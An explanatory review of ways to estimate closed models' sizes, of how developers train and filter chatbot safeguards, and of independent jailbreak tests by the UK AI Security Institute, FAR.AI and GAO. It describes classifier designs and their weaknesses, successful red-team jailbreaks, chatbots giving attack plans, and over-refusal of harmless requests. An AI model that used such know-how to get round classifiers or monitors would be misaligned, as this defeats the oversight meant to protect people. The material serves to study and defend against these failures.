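The first version of the paper, from April 2026, put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters and Claude Opus 4.6 at 5.3 trillion. Benjamin and Lawrence reran Li's code and found two major problems.

One was in the scoring. The first version subtracted a point for each wrong answer, which would have given small models negative scores on the hard tiers because they guess a lot. Li's paper said that it kept those negative scores, but the code replaced them with zero. This floor mainly helped the small models. Models under a billion parameters averaged about 5% with the floor and −39% without it, while those above 500 billion averaged 57% with it and 51% without it. This made accuracy appear to rise more slowly with size, so a closed model's lead over the open ones implied a larger difference in size. A ten-point lead implied 4.8 times the parameters with the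 floor and 2.3 times without it.

The other problem was flawed questions. Benjamin and Lawrence flagged 131 of the 1,400 as ambiguous or wrong, including a quarter of those about researchers, many of whom shared a name with another researcher. One question asked which country contains Cape Simpson, and the only accepted answer was Greenland, though Alaska and Antarctica each have one too.

After Benjamin and Lawrence removed the floor and the flagged questions, they estimated GPT-5.5 at about 1.5 trillion parameters and Opus 4.7 at about 1.1 trillion. They don't present 1.5 trillion as GPT-5.5's true size, but they think the drop from 9.7 trillion shows that the method is too sensitive to such choices. They still consider the basic idea sound, and Li's finding that recall rises steadily with the logarithm of size held up in their checks.

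Li replied in the comments on the post *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* and accepted the criticism. Li said that an AI agent and Claude Code had produced the paper, code and data in about four days, without outside review. When Li tried other combinations of penalty, floor and calibration models, the estimates ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 and from 6.4 to 40.8 trillion for Gemini 3.1 Pro. "No single point estimate is honest," Li wrote, and conceded that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models.

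Li had chosen the settings that best fitted the open-weight models. Benjamin and Lawrence responded that a smaller penalty fitted those models even better (R² = 0.925) and gave sizes for closed models that seemed quite low to them. Several scoring rules can fit the open-weight models about equally well and still give estimates for closed models that differ by trillions of parameters.

The revised paper drops the penalty, which makes the floor irrelevant, and reports bands. This is a clear improvement, but the estimates are still unsettled. Li's no-penalty scoring in the comment thread put GPT-5.5 at 7.6 trillion parameters, while the revision puts it at 4.7 trillion. Li reports that removing ambiguous questions moved individual frontier estimates by less than 5%, so most of that drop must have another cause, perhaps the changed set of calibration models.

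### When a model declines to answer

Claude Opus 4.8 scored 61.9%, which corresponds to an estimated 236 billion parameters, about a fifteenth of the estimate for Fable 5. Without reasoning, the estimates for successive versions of Opus are 892 billion (4.5), 1.3 trillion (4.6), 538 billion (4.7) and 236 billion (4.8). Li doesn't believe Anthropic shrank the model this much. The later versions decline to answer far more often, and the test counts a declined question as a fact the model doesn't know.

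Two older Claude models show how large this effect can be. In the fifth tier, Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined 15% of questions and Claude Sonnet 4 declined 85%. Their overall scores were 72.6% and 51.1%. On Li's line, that 21.5-point gap corresponds to a 22-fold difference in estimated size, with about 1.1 trillion parameters for 3.7 Sonnet and about 49 billion for Sonnet 4.

Li blames safety tuning. Refusal training may well be part of the cause, in which case a safeguard has distorted the size estimates. But the questions are harmless, and Li's grader counts "I don't know" as a refusal, so training a model not to make things up would have the same effect. Li treats the estimates for models that refuse often as lower bounds.

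The revised scoring favors models that guess instead of declining, because it doesn't penalize wrong answers and gives full credit for lucky ones. When GPT-4.1 didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer 98% to 99% of the time instead of declining, while Claude models averaged 11%. This may have contributed to GPT-4.1's estimated size of 2.2 trillion parameters, which is higher than the 1.6 trillion estimated for Opus 4.6.

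### Estimates from memorised text

A model's training text can also make it look larger or smaller than it is. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, then checked the references automatically against databases. Larger models gave more accurate references, and models generally did better on topics with more published work. Size and the amount of published work together explained 60% of the variation across 16 models from four families, but 74% to 94% within each family. Models in the same family probably have more similar training data, which may be why size predicts recall better within a family. If a company trains heavily on academic papers, its models could look larger on Li's test than they are.

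Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, tried to get around this by using 37 texts that practically every developer's training data contains, such as *Hamlet*, the Bible and the US Constitution, along with four obscure texts for comparison. Nikolić gave each model fragments of 4 to 24 words and asked for the next word. Each model received 123,000 prompts, covering six fragment lengths for each text, 100 positions at each length and five wordings of the request.

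It seems reasonable to assume that models have seen these texts about equally often. Nikolić ranked the texts by how well each model predicted them, then compared the rankings between every pair of models. The average correlation was 0.91 for the famous texts and 0.43 for the obscure ones.

A standard statistical technique, principal component analysis, then reduces each model's results to a single score, z. Nikolić fitted a curve to 19 open-weight dense models, which use all their parameters on every token:

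Size in billions = 41.18 × e^(0.62z)

Each extra unit of z means about 86% more parameters. When Nikolić left out each dense model in turn, every prediction was within a factor of two of the true size.

Mixture-of-experts models don't fit this curve, and a closed model may well be one, so Nikolić gives only a lower bound for closed models. The bound is half the curve's estimate or the size of the largest dense model that the closed model clearly beats, whichever is higher. On 16 open-weight mixture-of-experts models, the bound never exceeded the true size, but it was often far too low to be much use. It was 405 billion parameters for Kimi K2.5 and 111 billion for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro, though each has a trillion.

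Among the 21 closed models, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest bound, at 433 billion. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 all had a bound of 111 billion, which Nikolić interprets as a sign that OpenAI had stopped adding parameters and was improving its models in other ways. That conclusion seems too strong, because 111 billion is the size of Cohere's Command A, one of the dense reference models. All three OpenAI models clearly beat Command A but didn't clearly beat any larger reference model. MiMo-V2-Pro had the same bound, even though it has nine times as many parameters as Command A.

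### How the estimates compare

The table gives Li's revised estimates with their 90% bands. The recall figures for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 follow from their scores of 65.4% and 51.1% on Li's test.

| Model | Speed and price | Factual recall | Memorised text (lower bound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 200 billion | 390 billion (120 billion to 1.2 trillion) | 111 billion |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | — | 49 billion (15 to 160 billion) | 405 billion |
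| GPT-4.1 | — | 2.2 trillion (0.7 to 6.9 trillion) | 111 billion |
| GPT-5.4 | — | 1.1 trillion (0.3 to 3.4 trillion) | 111 billion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | — | 1.6 trillion (0.5 to 5.1 trillion) | 433 billion |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | — | 236 billion (74 to 753 billion) | — |
| Claude Fable 5 | — | 3.5 trillion (1.1 to 11.2 trillion) | — |
| GPT-5.5 | — | 4.7 trillion (1.5 to 15.1 trillion) | — |

The three methods give compatible estimates for GPT-4o. Erdil's estimate of 200 billion parameters is within Li's range and above Nikolić's lower bound. The first version of Li's paper estimated 720 billion, so the revision brought Li's estimate closer to Erdil's.

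The estimates for Claude Sonnet 4 clearly conflict, since Nikolić's lower bound is more than twice the top of Li's range. In Nikolić's test, a model gives its best guess at the next word of a famous text, so it is less likely to refuse. The higher figure is more believable and supports Li's view that refusals lowered Sonnet 4's score.

The two methods also disagree about whether GPT-4.1 or Claude Opus 4.6 is larger. Li's estimates put GPT-4.1 at about 1.4 times the size of Opus. Nikolić's curve, before the reduction to a lower bound, puts Opus at 866 billion parameters and GPT-4.1 at 122 billion, making Opus about seven times the size of GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1's guessing might explain some of the disagreement, but at least one of the methods is affected by something other than size.

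GPT-4 scored 68.6% on Li's test, which corresponds to about 620 billion parameters. The outside estimate of 1.8 trillion is 2.9 times as large, just within the 90% band. The score is weak support for that estimate at best, because it is just as consistent with a size of 300 billion.

There is some evidence that OpenAI's models have grown. GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 scored between 68% and 72% without reasoning, and GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%. Li takes this as a real increase in size. OpenAI could also have changed the training data or made the model more willing to guess, so the higher score isn't proof. But an increase in parameters seems the most likely explanation, because the score puts GPT-5.5 at roughly four times the estimated size of GPT-5.4.

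Li's highest estimate, 5.3 trillion parameters, is for GPT-5.5 Pro, though Pro probably isn't a separate, larger model. Li measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to questions they both got wrong. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro did so 56% of the time, while models from different companies almost never did. This suggests that GPT-5 Pro runs on the same parameters as GPT-5 but uses more computation for each answer. The same is probably true of GPT-5.5 Pro, whose score was only 0.8 points higher than GPT-5.5's.

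### Training compute and GPT-6

Parameter counts are a poor guide to training compute. Moonshot trained Kimi K2, which has 32 billion active parameters, on 15.5 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took about 6 × 3.2 × 10¹⁰ × 1.55 × 10¹³ = 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is more than nine times GPT-3's training compute, although Kimi K2 has less than a fifth as many active parameters.

Across the field as a whole, training compute has also grown much faster than model size. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows 5× a year, doubling about every five months. It has grown roughly 10,000-fold since 2020, while the largest open-weight model of July 2026 was only 16 times the size of GPT-3. A chart of model sizes would therefore not show most of the growth in investment.

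OpenAI has described GPT-6 Astra in terms of hardware rather than parameters. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company said the model took its largest training run to date, on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas. It was also the first OpenAI model whose training other models played a significant part in supervising. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said no earlier run had used more than 100,000 GPUs. The article also mentions plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online for what comes next.

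The number of GPUs isn't enough to work out Astra's size. Suppose each of 100,000 GPUs sustained 10¹⁵ operations per second for 90 days (the rate and duration are invented). The run would use about 7.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 2,500 times GPT-3's training compute. That would be enough to train a model with 2.5 trillion active parameters at Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, or 800 billion at 200 tokens per parameter. A mixture-of-experts design could have many times more parameters in total. Any compute that OpenAI spent on post-training would lower both estimates by leaving less for pretraining.

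## Developers' experiments: how chatbot safeguards work

Post-training also gives a chatbot its first safeguards. Unlike outsiders, developers can add one safeguard, leave the rest of the system alone and send the same prompts to both versions. But they also write the test questions, set the pass mark and choose which results to publish.

### Learning from human ratings

GPT-3 would continue a harmful request as readily as any other text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned it into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. First, 40 contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. Next, the contractors ranked several of the model's answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a second model, the reward model, to predict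 the rankings by giving each answer a score. If two scores differ by d, the predicted chance that a contractor prefers the higher-scoring answer is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), so a gap of 1 means a 73% chance. Finally, the trained GPT-3 answered another 31,000 prompts while a program adjusted its parameters to raise its answers' scores.

At equal size, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. The effect on harmful output was much smaller. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when the prompt asked it to be respectful, and it did not improve significantly on two tests of bias. The method trains a model to give the answers its raters reward. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that these answers reflected the preferences of their contractors and researchers rather than human values in general.

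### Training against written principles

Anthropic's raters had rewarded evasive answers, so the company's early assistant often refused controversial questions, and one objectionable request could leave it evasive for the rest of the conversation. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues replaced the human ratings of harm with about ten written principles.

The team started with a model trained only to be helpful. In their example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app. The team then prompts the model to list what is harmful about its answer and to rewrite it. In the new version, the model says that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. The team repeated the process with principles drawn at random, then trained a model on the final rewrites. In a second stage, this model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt,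 and an AI model picked the one that better fitted a principle. These choices replaced human rankings of harm in training the reward model, though humans still rated helpfulness.

Crowdworkers judged the resulting models less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than older models trained on human ratings. However, the workers had instructions to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, which counted against the older models. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the method reduces evasiveness than that it prevents harm. The method also made the rules easy to inspect, because they were ten written principles rather than tens of thousands of ratings. Bai and colleagues admit they chose the principles in a "fairly ad hoc" way.

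### Reasoning about the policy before answering

Both methods use the developer's rules to produce training examples, but the trained model has to infer the rules from those examples. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how to teach a reasoning model the text of the rules.

OpenAI first trains a model to reason and be helpful, without any safety data. It then puts the relevant safety policy into the prompt, collects the model's reasoning and answers, and filters them with a reward model that is also given the policy. Before training on these examples, OpenAI deletes the policy from the prompts, so the model has to learn to recall the policy and reason about it without seeing it. Finally, it applies reinforcement learning, with the same reward model scoring the answers. In OpenAI's example, a user sends a disguised request for help with avoiding the police. In its reasoning,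 o1 works out what the user wants and finds the rule against helping with crime, then it refuses.

OpenAI reported that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and also did well at answering harmless questions that sound harmful. Earlier training had tended to improve one of these abilities while worsening the other. But o1 differed from those models in many ways besides its new safety training method, so the comparison can't show how much that method contributed.

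### Separate classifiers

All three methods leave the decision to refuse with the model that the attacker is trying to manipulate. By 2025, universal jailbreaks that worked on most refusal-trained models were easy to find online, according to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses separate models to screen the chatbot's inputs and outputs.

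Training starts from another "constitution", this time a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. The one for chemical weapons permits explanations of high-school chemistry and restricts help with obtaining or purifying controlled chemicals. A model without safety training generates requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Programs translate and paraphrase these examples and combine them with known jailbreaks, and a language model generates further attacks. The researchers add harmless text to reduce false alarms, then train two classifiers on all of this data.

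The input classifier checks the user's message. After each token the chatbot writes, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off. It can't undo this, so a single estimate above the threshold wrongly stops a harmless answer. Training gradually puts more weight on the classifier's highest estimate so far, which penalises such mistakes.

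Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. They tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 per jailbreak. A grading program compared the answers they obtained with those of an unguarded model and passed any that earned at least half as many points for detail. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% range: 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports, none of which answered all ten questions. When answers had to be as detailed as the unguarded model's, the most successful participant's reports answered six questions between them.

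Such gaps badly hinder a project that needs many correct answers. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This is only a rough illustration, because real steps vary in difficulty and an attacker may already know some of them.

The prototype, though, refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, and a filter that strict makes harmful requests much easier to block. The testing also revealed a programming error outside the classifiers that let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer.

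Sharma and colleagues replayed a random tenth of the attackers' prompts against versions of the system with different safeguards, to find out which parts mattered.

| Safeguards | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| Refusal training | 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training, input and output classifiers | 0.5% |

This comparison is clean, but it reuses recorded prompts that people wrote to get past classifiers. They often changed the question so much that even an unguarded model gave little harmful detail. People facing refusal training alone would have written different prompts and probably succeeded far more often than 14% of the time.

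The team's next experiment supports that guess. It used 5,681 jailbreak attempts that had all worked on an unguarded model and relied on techniques absent from the classifiers' training. Of these, 86% succeeded against refusal training alone, but fewer than 5% succeeded against a new pair of classifiers. The new classifiers were smaller, had a much longer list of permitted content and covered only chemical weapons. They raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000 real ones, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the chatbot. The paper's abstract presents these figures alongside the thousands of hours of red-teaming, but the red-teamers had attacked the prototype with the 44% refusal rate.

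People did break a related system soon afterwards. Anthropic ran a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons, and 339 participants got past the classifiers on the first question. Four answered all eight. Each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and the average was 50. The grader told them when an answer was good enough, which is help a real attacker would lack. On the sixth question they needed at least 40 rounds of this feedback.

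Anthropic also argues that jailbreaks make the answers worse. Across the eight questions, answers from successful jailbreaks averaged 4.8 points for detail, compared with 7.0 for an unguarded model. Part of that gap comes from the challenge's rules, because participants moved on as soon as they passed. On one question, the jailbroken answers scored higher, 4.8 to 4.4.

### The price of a false alarm

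When harmful requests are rare, a filter that refuses an extra 0.4% of harmless requests can block far more harmless requests than harmful ones. If one request in 100,000 is harmful, a rate chosen only for illustration, then 10 million requests include 100 harmful ones and 9,999,900 harmless ones. The filter wrongly blocks about 40,000 of the harmless requests. Even if it also blocks 95 of the 100 harmful ones, only about one blocked request in 420 is harmful.

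| Harmless requests blocked | Blocked out of 10 million | Per harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| 44%, as with the 2025 prototype | 4.4 million | 44,000 |
| 0.4%, about the rate of the improved version | 40,000 | 400 |
| 0.05%, as with the 2026 system described below | 5,000 | 50 |

Whether 400 is too many depends on the harm. It may be acceptable for obstructing a biological weapon but far too many for stopping a rude poem. The developer controls the number by setting the threshold. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false alarms.

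False alarms can also be concentrated in one subject even when the average rate is low. If 1% of all requests concerned chemistry and every false alarm fell on them, an overall rate of 0.4% would mean that the filter blocked 40% of chemistry requests. The real concentration was less extreme, but Sharma and colleagues found that refusals rose more noticeably for chemistry questions than for general traffic.

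### Why weapons of mass destruction came first

Anthropic first required classifiers for Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. Its safety policy called for stronger protections, known as AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), once a model could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, make or use weapons of mass destruction. The previous level relied on refusal training to stop such requests. Opus 4 did clearly better than earlier models on tests related to these weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) explains that the company had not established that Opus 4 crossed the threshold but could no longer rule it out, so it added the safeguards as a precaution. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons.

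Severity is one reason to start there, and this class of harm also suits classifiers unusually well. The experts Anthropic consulted expected an amateur to need help with dozens of questions over weeks or months. A safeguard can therefore let an occasional fact through and still obstruct the project, as long as no single jailbreak works every time. Few users have a legitimate need for the blocked material, which limits false alarms and the number of people with a reason to attack the filter. Anthropic accepts that its protection is weaker if a little help is enough.

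Developers can respond to a new jailbreak by retraining the classifier. Anthropic tested this on about 16,000 prompts from the earlier red-teaming, split by date. A language model wrote variations on the attacks in the first half, and the team trained a classifier on them. The attack success rate on the second half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes, though deploying one can take days. Retraining also raised the false alarm rate on a set of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%.

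With repairs this quick, Anthropic expected highly effective public jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in every five to ten, which would still be 37 to 73 days a year. It made this forecast before the public could use Opus 4 with the classifiers.

### Watching accounts

Those repairs depend on monitoring to find jailbreaks. Anthropic runs a second set of classifiers on stored conversations. These can be larger and more accurate because they don't have to keep up with a live answer, but they find the problem after the user has read the answer. The company also pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks. When Opus 4 launched, it offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for reports of universal jailbreaks.

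Anthropic (2026) described operations that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, ranging from scams and surveillance to biological misuse, and reported using what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. These cases show that monitoring catches some misuse, but they can't be used to calculate a success rate because nobody knows how many other operations went unnoticed. A developer could estimate the rate by planting fake misuse among real accounts, but the rate for its own testers might differ from the rate for real misusers.

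### The 2026 successor

One of the 2025 classifiers read the request and the other read the answer, so neither could use the whole conversation to judge what an answer meant. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers had learned to exploit this weakness, but that their attacks damaged the model's abilities. Two attacks cut Opus 4's score on a test of difficult science questions from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other. The difference between the two suggests that attackers could find less damaging ones.

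The Anthropic team fixed the weakness with an exchange classifier, which reads the request and the answer together as the chatbot writes. It cost 50% more to run than the old pair. To save money, the team then put a small classifier in front that passes only suspicious conversations, about 10% of traffic, to the larger one. The small classifier can be oversensitive because a false alarm at that stage uses only a little extra computation and the user never notices it.

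In the final version, a linear probe takes over the first stage. It multiplies activations the chatbot already computes by learned weights, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm. For one mid-sized open-weight model, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this would take about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. In training, the researchers average the probe's scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd word doesn't trigger it.

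The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and blocking depends on a weighted average of the two scores. The probe and classifier work better together than either does alone because they tend to make different mistakes.

The team paid people to try to make each version answer eight questions about weapons. In the table, a jailbreak is serious if it got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

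| System | Cost relative to older pair | Serious jailbreaks | Attack queries | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two-stage system with probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The reduction in computation is large and plausible. If the older pair of classifiers added the 23.7% that Sharma and colleagues measured, the final system would add less than 1%.

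The improvement in security is less certain. The final system had the lowest rate of serious jailbreaks, but that rate is based on a single jailbreak in 198,000 queries. At the older pair's rate, that many queries would produce 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, but one or none about 12% of the time by chance. At the exchange classifier's rate, they would produce one or none about half the time. The three newer systems together had 8 serious jailbreaks in 993,000 queries, which is decent evidence that reading the whole exchange helps. There is little evidence that the probe made the system safer. The team also changed the chatbot being guarded and, partway through, the questions and payments, so the comparison wasn't perfectly controlled.

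Most of the drop in over-refusal came before the new design. Cunningham and colleagues compare their final rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own rebuilt version of the older pair refused only 0.073%. The final system refused slightly more than the two-stage system without a probe.

Paid attackers found no universal jailbreak for the final version in an estimated 1,736 hours. Paid attackers also found none for the earlier two-stage system, but experts outside the bounty program broke it using automated tools and a lot of effort. Later tests by outsiders are a better guide than the bounty results to how well deployed safeguards resist attacks.

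### From weapons to hacking

Anthropic extended its classifiers to cyber misuse as its models became better at finding and exploiting software flaws. ITPro reported that Claude Opus 4.7 came with safeguards that block prohibited or high-risk cybersecurity requests. Anthropic had also tried to weaken the model's hacking skills during training. Fable 5's cyber safeguards, as SC Media describes them, have the same two-stage design as the 2026 weapons system.

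Cybersecurity is a harder case because attackers and defenders do much of the same work. A company may hire someone to break into its network in order to find the weak points, and the request looks the same whether or not the company agreed to it. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four groups:

| Group | Example | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block |
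| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better verify users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many, block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches | Allow, with some false alarms |

Anthropic deliberately blocks part of the third group, which *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a "safety margin". The classifier stops requests that are probably harmless so that an attacker who gets slightly past it still hasn't reached anything dangerous. Fable 5's margin was much wider than any earlier model's. An update in June 2026 blocked one newly reported bypass in over 99% of attempts, but it also flagged routine coding and debugging more often.

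The 0.05% refusal rate from the weapons experiment is therefore a poor guide to how much these broader filters disrupt legitimate use. At launch, under 5% of Fable 5 sessions switched to a weaker model. As The Hacker News (2026) pointed out, that share includes correctly blocked requests, so it is an upper limit on the disruption rather than a false-alarm rate. It also can't be compared directly with the 0.05%, because a session can contain many requests.

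Better rules can reduce the number of harmless requests caught by a wide safety margin. By August, Anthropic had rewritten the constitution of Fable 5's broad biology classifier to describe harmless uses in detail and retrained the classifier, which cut biology-related switches by about 85% in the company's tests. The filter still covered virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch but still trigger more often than Opus 5's.

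A more accurate classifier can only partly help professionals whose work looks like an attack, because it lacks information about who they are and what they have permission to do. Anthropic asks them for this information through its *Cyber Verification Program*. Since October 2026, approved security workers have been able to apply for three levels of access with reduced blocking. In return, they must generally let Anthropic retain their data and have people review what its automated monitors flag.

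## Independent tests: how well deployed safeguards hold

Outside testers set their own questions, publish results that a developer might prefer to leave out, and can put several companies' products through the same test. Their findings seem to conflict. A UK government body got past the safeguards of every system it tested, while a nonprofit sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models and found no reliable way past the safeguards of two of them.

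### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) draws on two years of testing and covers models released up to October 2025. The Institute, a government organisation that attacks models with their developers' cooperation, found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. With these jailbreaks, the models gave forbidden information about as accurately as similarly capable models with no safeguards, so Anthropic's finding that jailbreaks tend to make answers less detailed offers little reassurance.

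Breaking the safeguards had become harder, though. The Institute compared two leading models released six months apart, using requests for help with biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the earlier model's safeguards with a publicly known weakness. The later model took over 7 hours and required a new jailbreak, which the Institute put at about 40 times the effort.

The Institute compared two models without naming them. If different companies made them, some of the gap may reflect differences between companies rather than six months of progress. The Institute expects a novice to need far longer than an expert to develop a similar attack. But a novice can also find a working jailbreak online, so protection against novices depends heavily on how quickly the company notices and fixes the jailbreak. The Institute also cautions that it measured whether models complied, and a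 model's answer can be wrong or one a novice couldn't use.

Biological misuse is one of the most heavily defended subjects. On other subjects, the Institute often found jailbreaks much more easily, and models answered some malicious requests with no jailbreak at all. Basic attacks that anyone could look up still worked on some very recent systems. For those systems, little had changed since May 2024, when the Institute tested five models and found all of them vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, as Holyrood's *AI chatbots ‘highly vulnerable’ to dangerous prompts, UK Government finds* reported. The Institute attributes the differences mainly to how much effort each company puts into its defences and which products it applies them to.

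Government testers can have advantages that other attackers lack. According to CyberScoop, during work on GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI gave the Institute prototypes of its safeguards, models without guardrails, internal policy guidance and access to its monitoring models. Anthropic gave UK and US government researchers access to its classifiers. If the testers had similar help in the timed comparison, an equally skilled outsider would probably need more than 7 hours.

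The Institute later made progress towards a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 in a brief testing window, so it is unclear how long a complete one would have taken.

### The price of an automated attack

Expert hours are hard to compare across models because experts differ and get better with practice. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, instead used a toolkit that automatically generates variations on known jailbreaks, described in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). In July 2026, FAR.AI reported the results of running the same attacks against four models under the same conditions.

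An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as hacking. FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker using its toolkit would have to spend to find one.

| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for one that worked in every domain, $24 for hacking alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
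| Claude Fable 5 | None found; probably over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably over $14,000 |

The gap between Grok 4.5 and the two strongest models is at least 240-fold. This kind of result is the most informative in the field because all four models were tested with the same attacker, questions and pass mark.

The $14,000 figure is a lower limit because it comes from a search that found nothing. The true cost could be $15,000 or $1 million, or the toolkit might never succeed. FAR.AI says it held some attacks back and that its figures assume a low-effort attacker. On some models, a skilled person who could learn from what worked found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. The estimates also assume that the attacker already has the toolkit, though some of its ingredients came from public forums and took about fifteen minutes to find.

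FAR.AI warns that these figures aren't market prices. Still, $14,000 is not much money for an organised group.

When only two of four companies have strong safeguards, attackers can turn to the other two. FAR.AI argues that an attacker refused by one model will try another, so the least protected frontier model within reach largely determines everyone's security. This holds if that model is capable enough to help. When only the best-defended models have a dangerous skill, their safeguards still delay attackers. The UK AI Security Institute calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", during which governments and companies can prepare before the skill becomes cheap and widely available.

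The same leaderboard gives some reason for optimism about the weaker models, because every weakness FAR.AI found involved a known class of attack that other developers already defended against. FAR.AI has proposed those defences as a minimum standard. A model that meets it could still be vulnerable to a new attack.

### Government investigators with ordinary accounts

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to find out what a malicious person could get from products that anyone can sign up for. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) describes the tests and places them in spring 2026. Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026) dates them to May. GAO completed its report in October and released it on November 18.

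The investigators chose two scenarios with experts' help: a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. They randomly assigned two chatbots to each scenario. Each of the four took less than 12 hours to produce information that GAO judged sufficient to plan and carry out an attack.

Each chatbot's safeguards reacted at some point, by refusing, removing information or suspending the account, but the investigators got past them with techniques that GAO calls common and does not publish. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) relays further details of the test. The investigators posed as ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI. They began with prewritten prompts from a US standards agency, a research organisation and academic studies, which failed on all four chatbots. They succeeded only after adapting their questions to the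 chatbots' replies. They had planned to give up on a chatbot after 24 working hours, but got past each one's safeguards in less than half that time.

One company suspended the investigators' account after testing had ended. Suspending an account after the chatbot has provided a plan is too late to withhold that plan, but it may help the police or prevent the user from getting another.

Readers can't use these tests to rank the companies. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) notes that the investigators tested each chatbot only once and did not disclose which one produced which result. The published results also don't show how a chatbot would have done in the other scenario, or how often it would fail if the investigators repeated the test.

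The agency also left much of each plan untested. Its investigators consulted a bomb squad commander and an electricity industry specialist and checked whether the suggested materials were available, but they built no device and attacked nothing. According to Brinsa, GAO acknowledges that it could not verify every step because of safety concerns and lack of time. It used "viable" to mean that a person could probably carry out the plan, not that the attack would succeed.

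According to Raw Story, the companies' more serious objection was that the tests had no control group to show whether someone could have found the same material with a search engine. GAO itself says that the information wasn't new, and that the chatbots combined it within hours rather than weeks or months. That could matter a great deal to an impatient or unskilled attacker. But the tests didn't include people doing the same task unaided, so the time saved is a judgement rather than a measurement.

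In a controlled study, the UK AI Security Institute asked people without a scientific background to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. The odds of writing feasible instructions were 4.7 times as high for those who used frontier models as for those who used only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). For example, if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, about 54% of the model group would have. The result shows that a model can help substantially more than a search engine alone, but it doesn't carry over to bombs or power stations.

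SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, objected that the investigators had used a paid US account. The company considers such accounts lower-risk and moderates them differently. This may help explain the result, but it is a weak defence because an attacker can also pay for a subscription.

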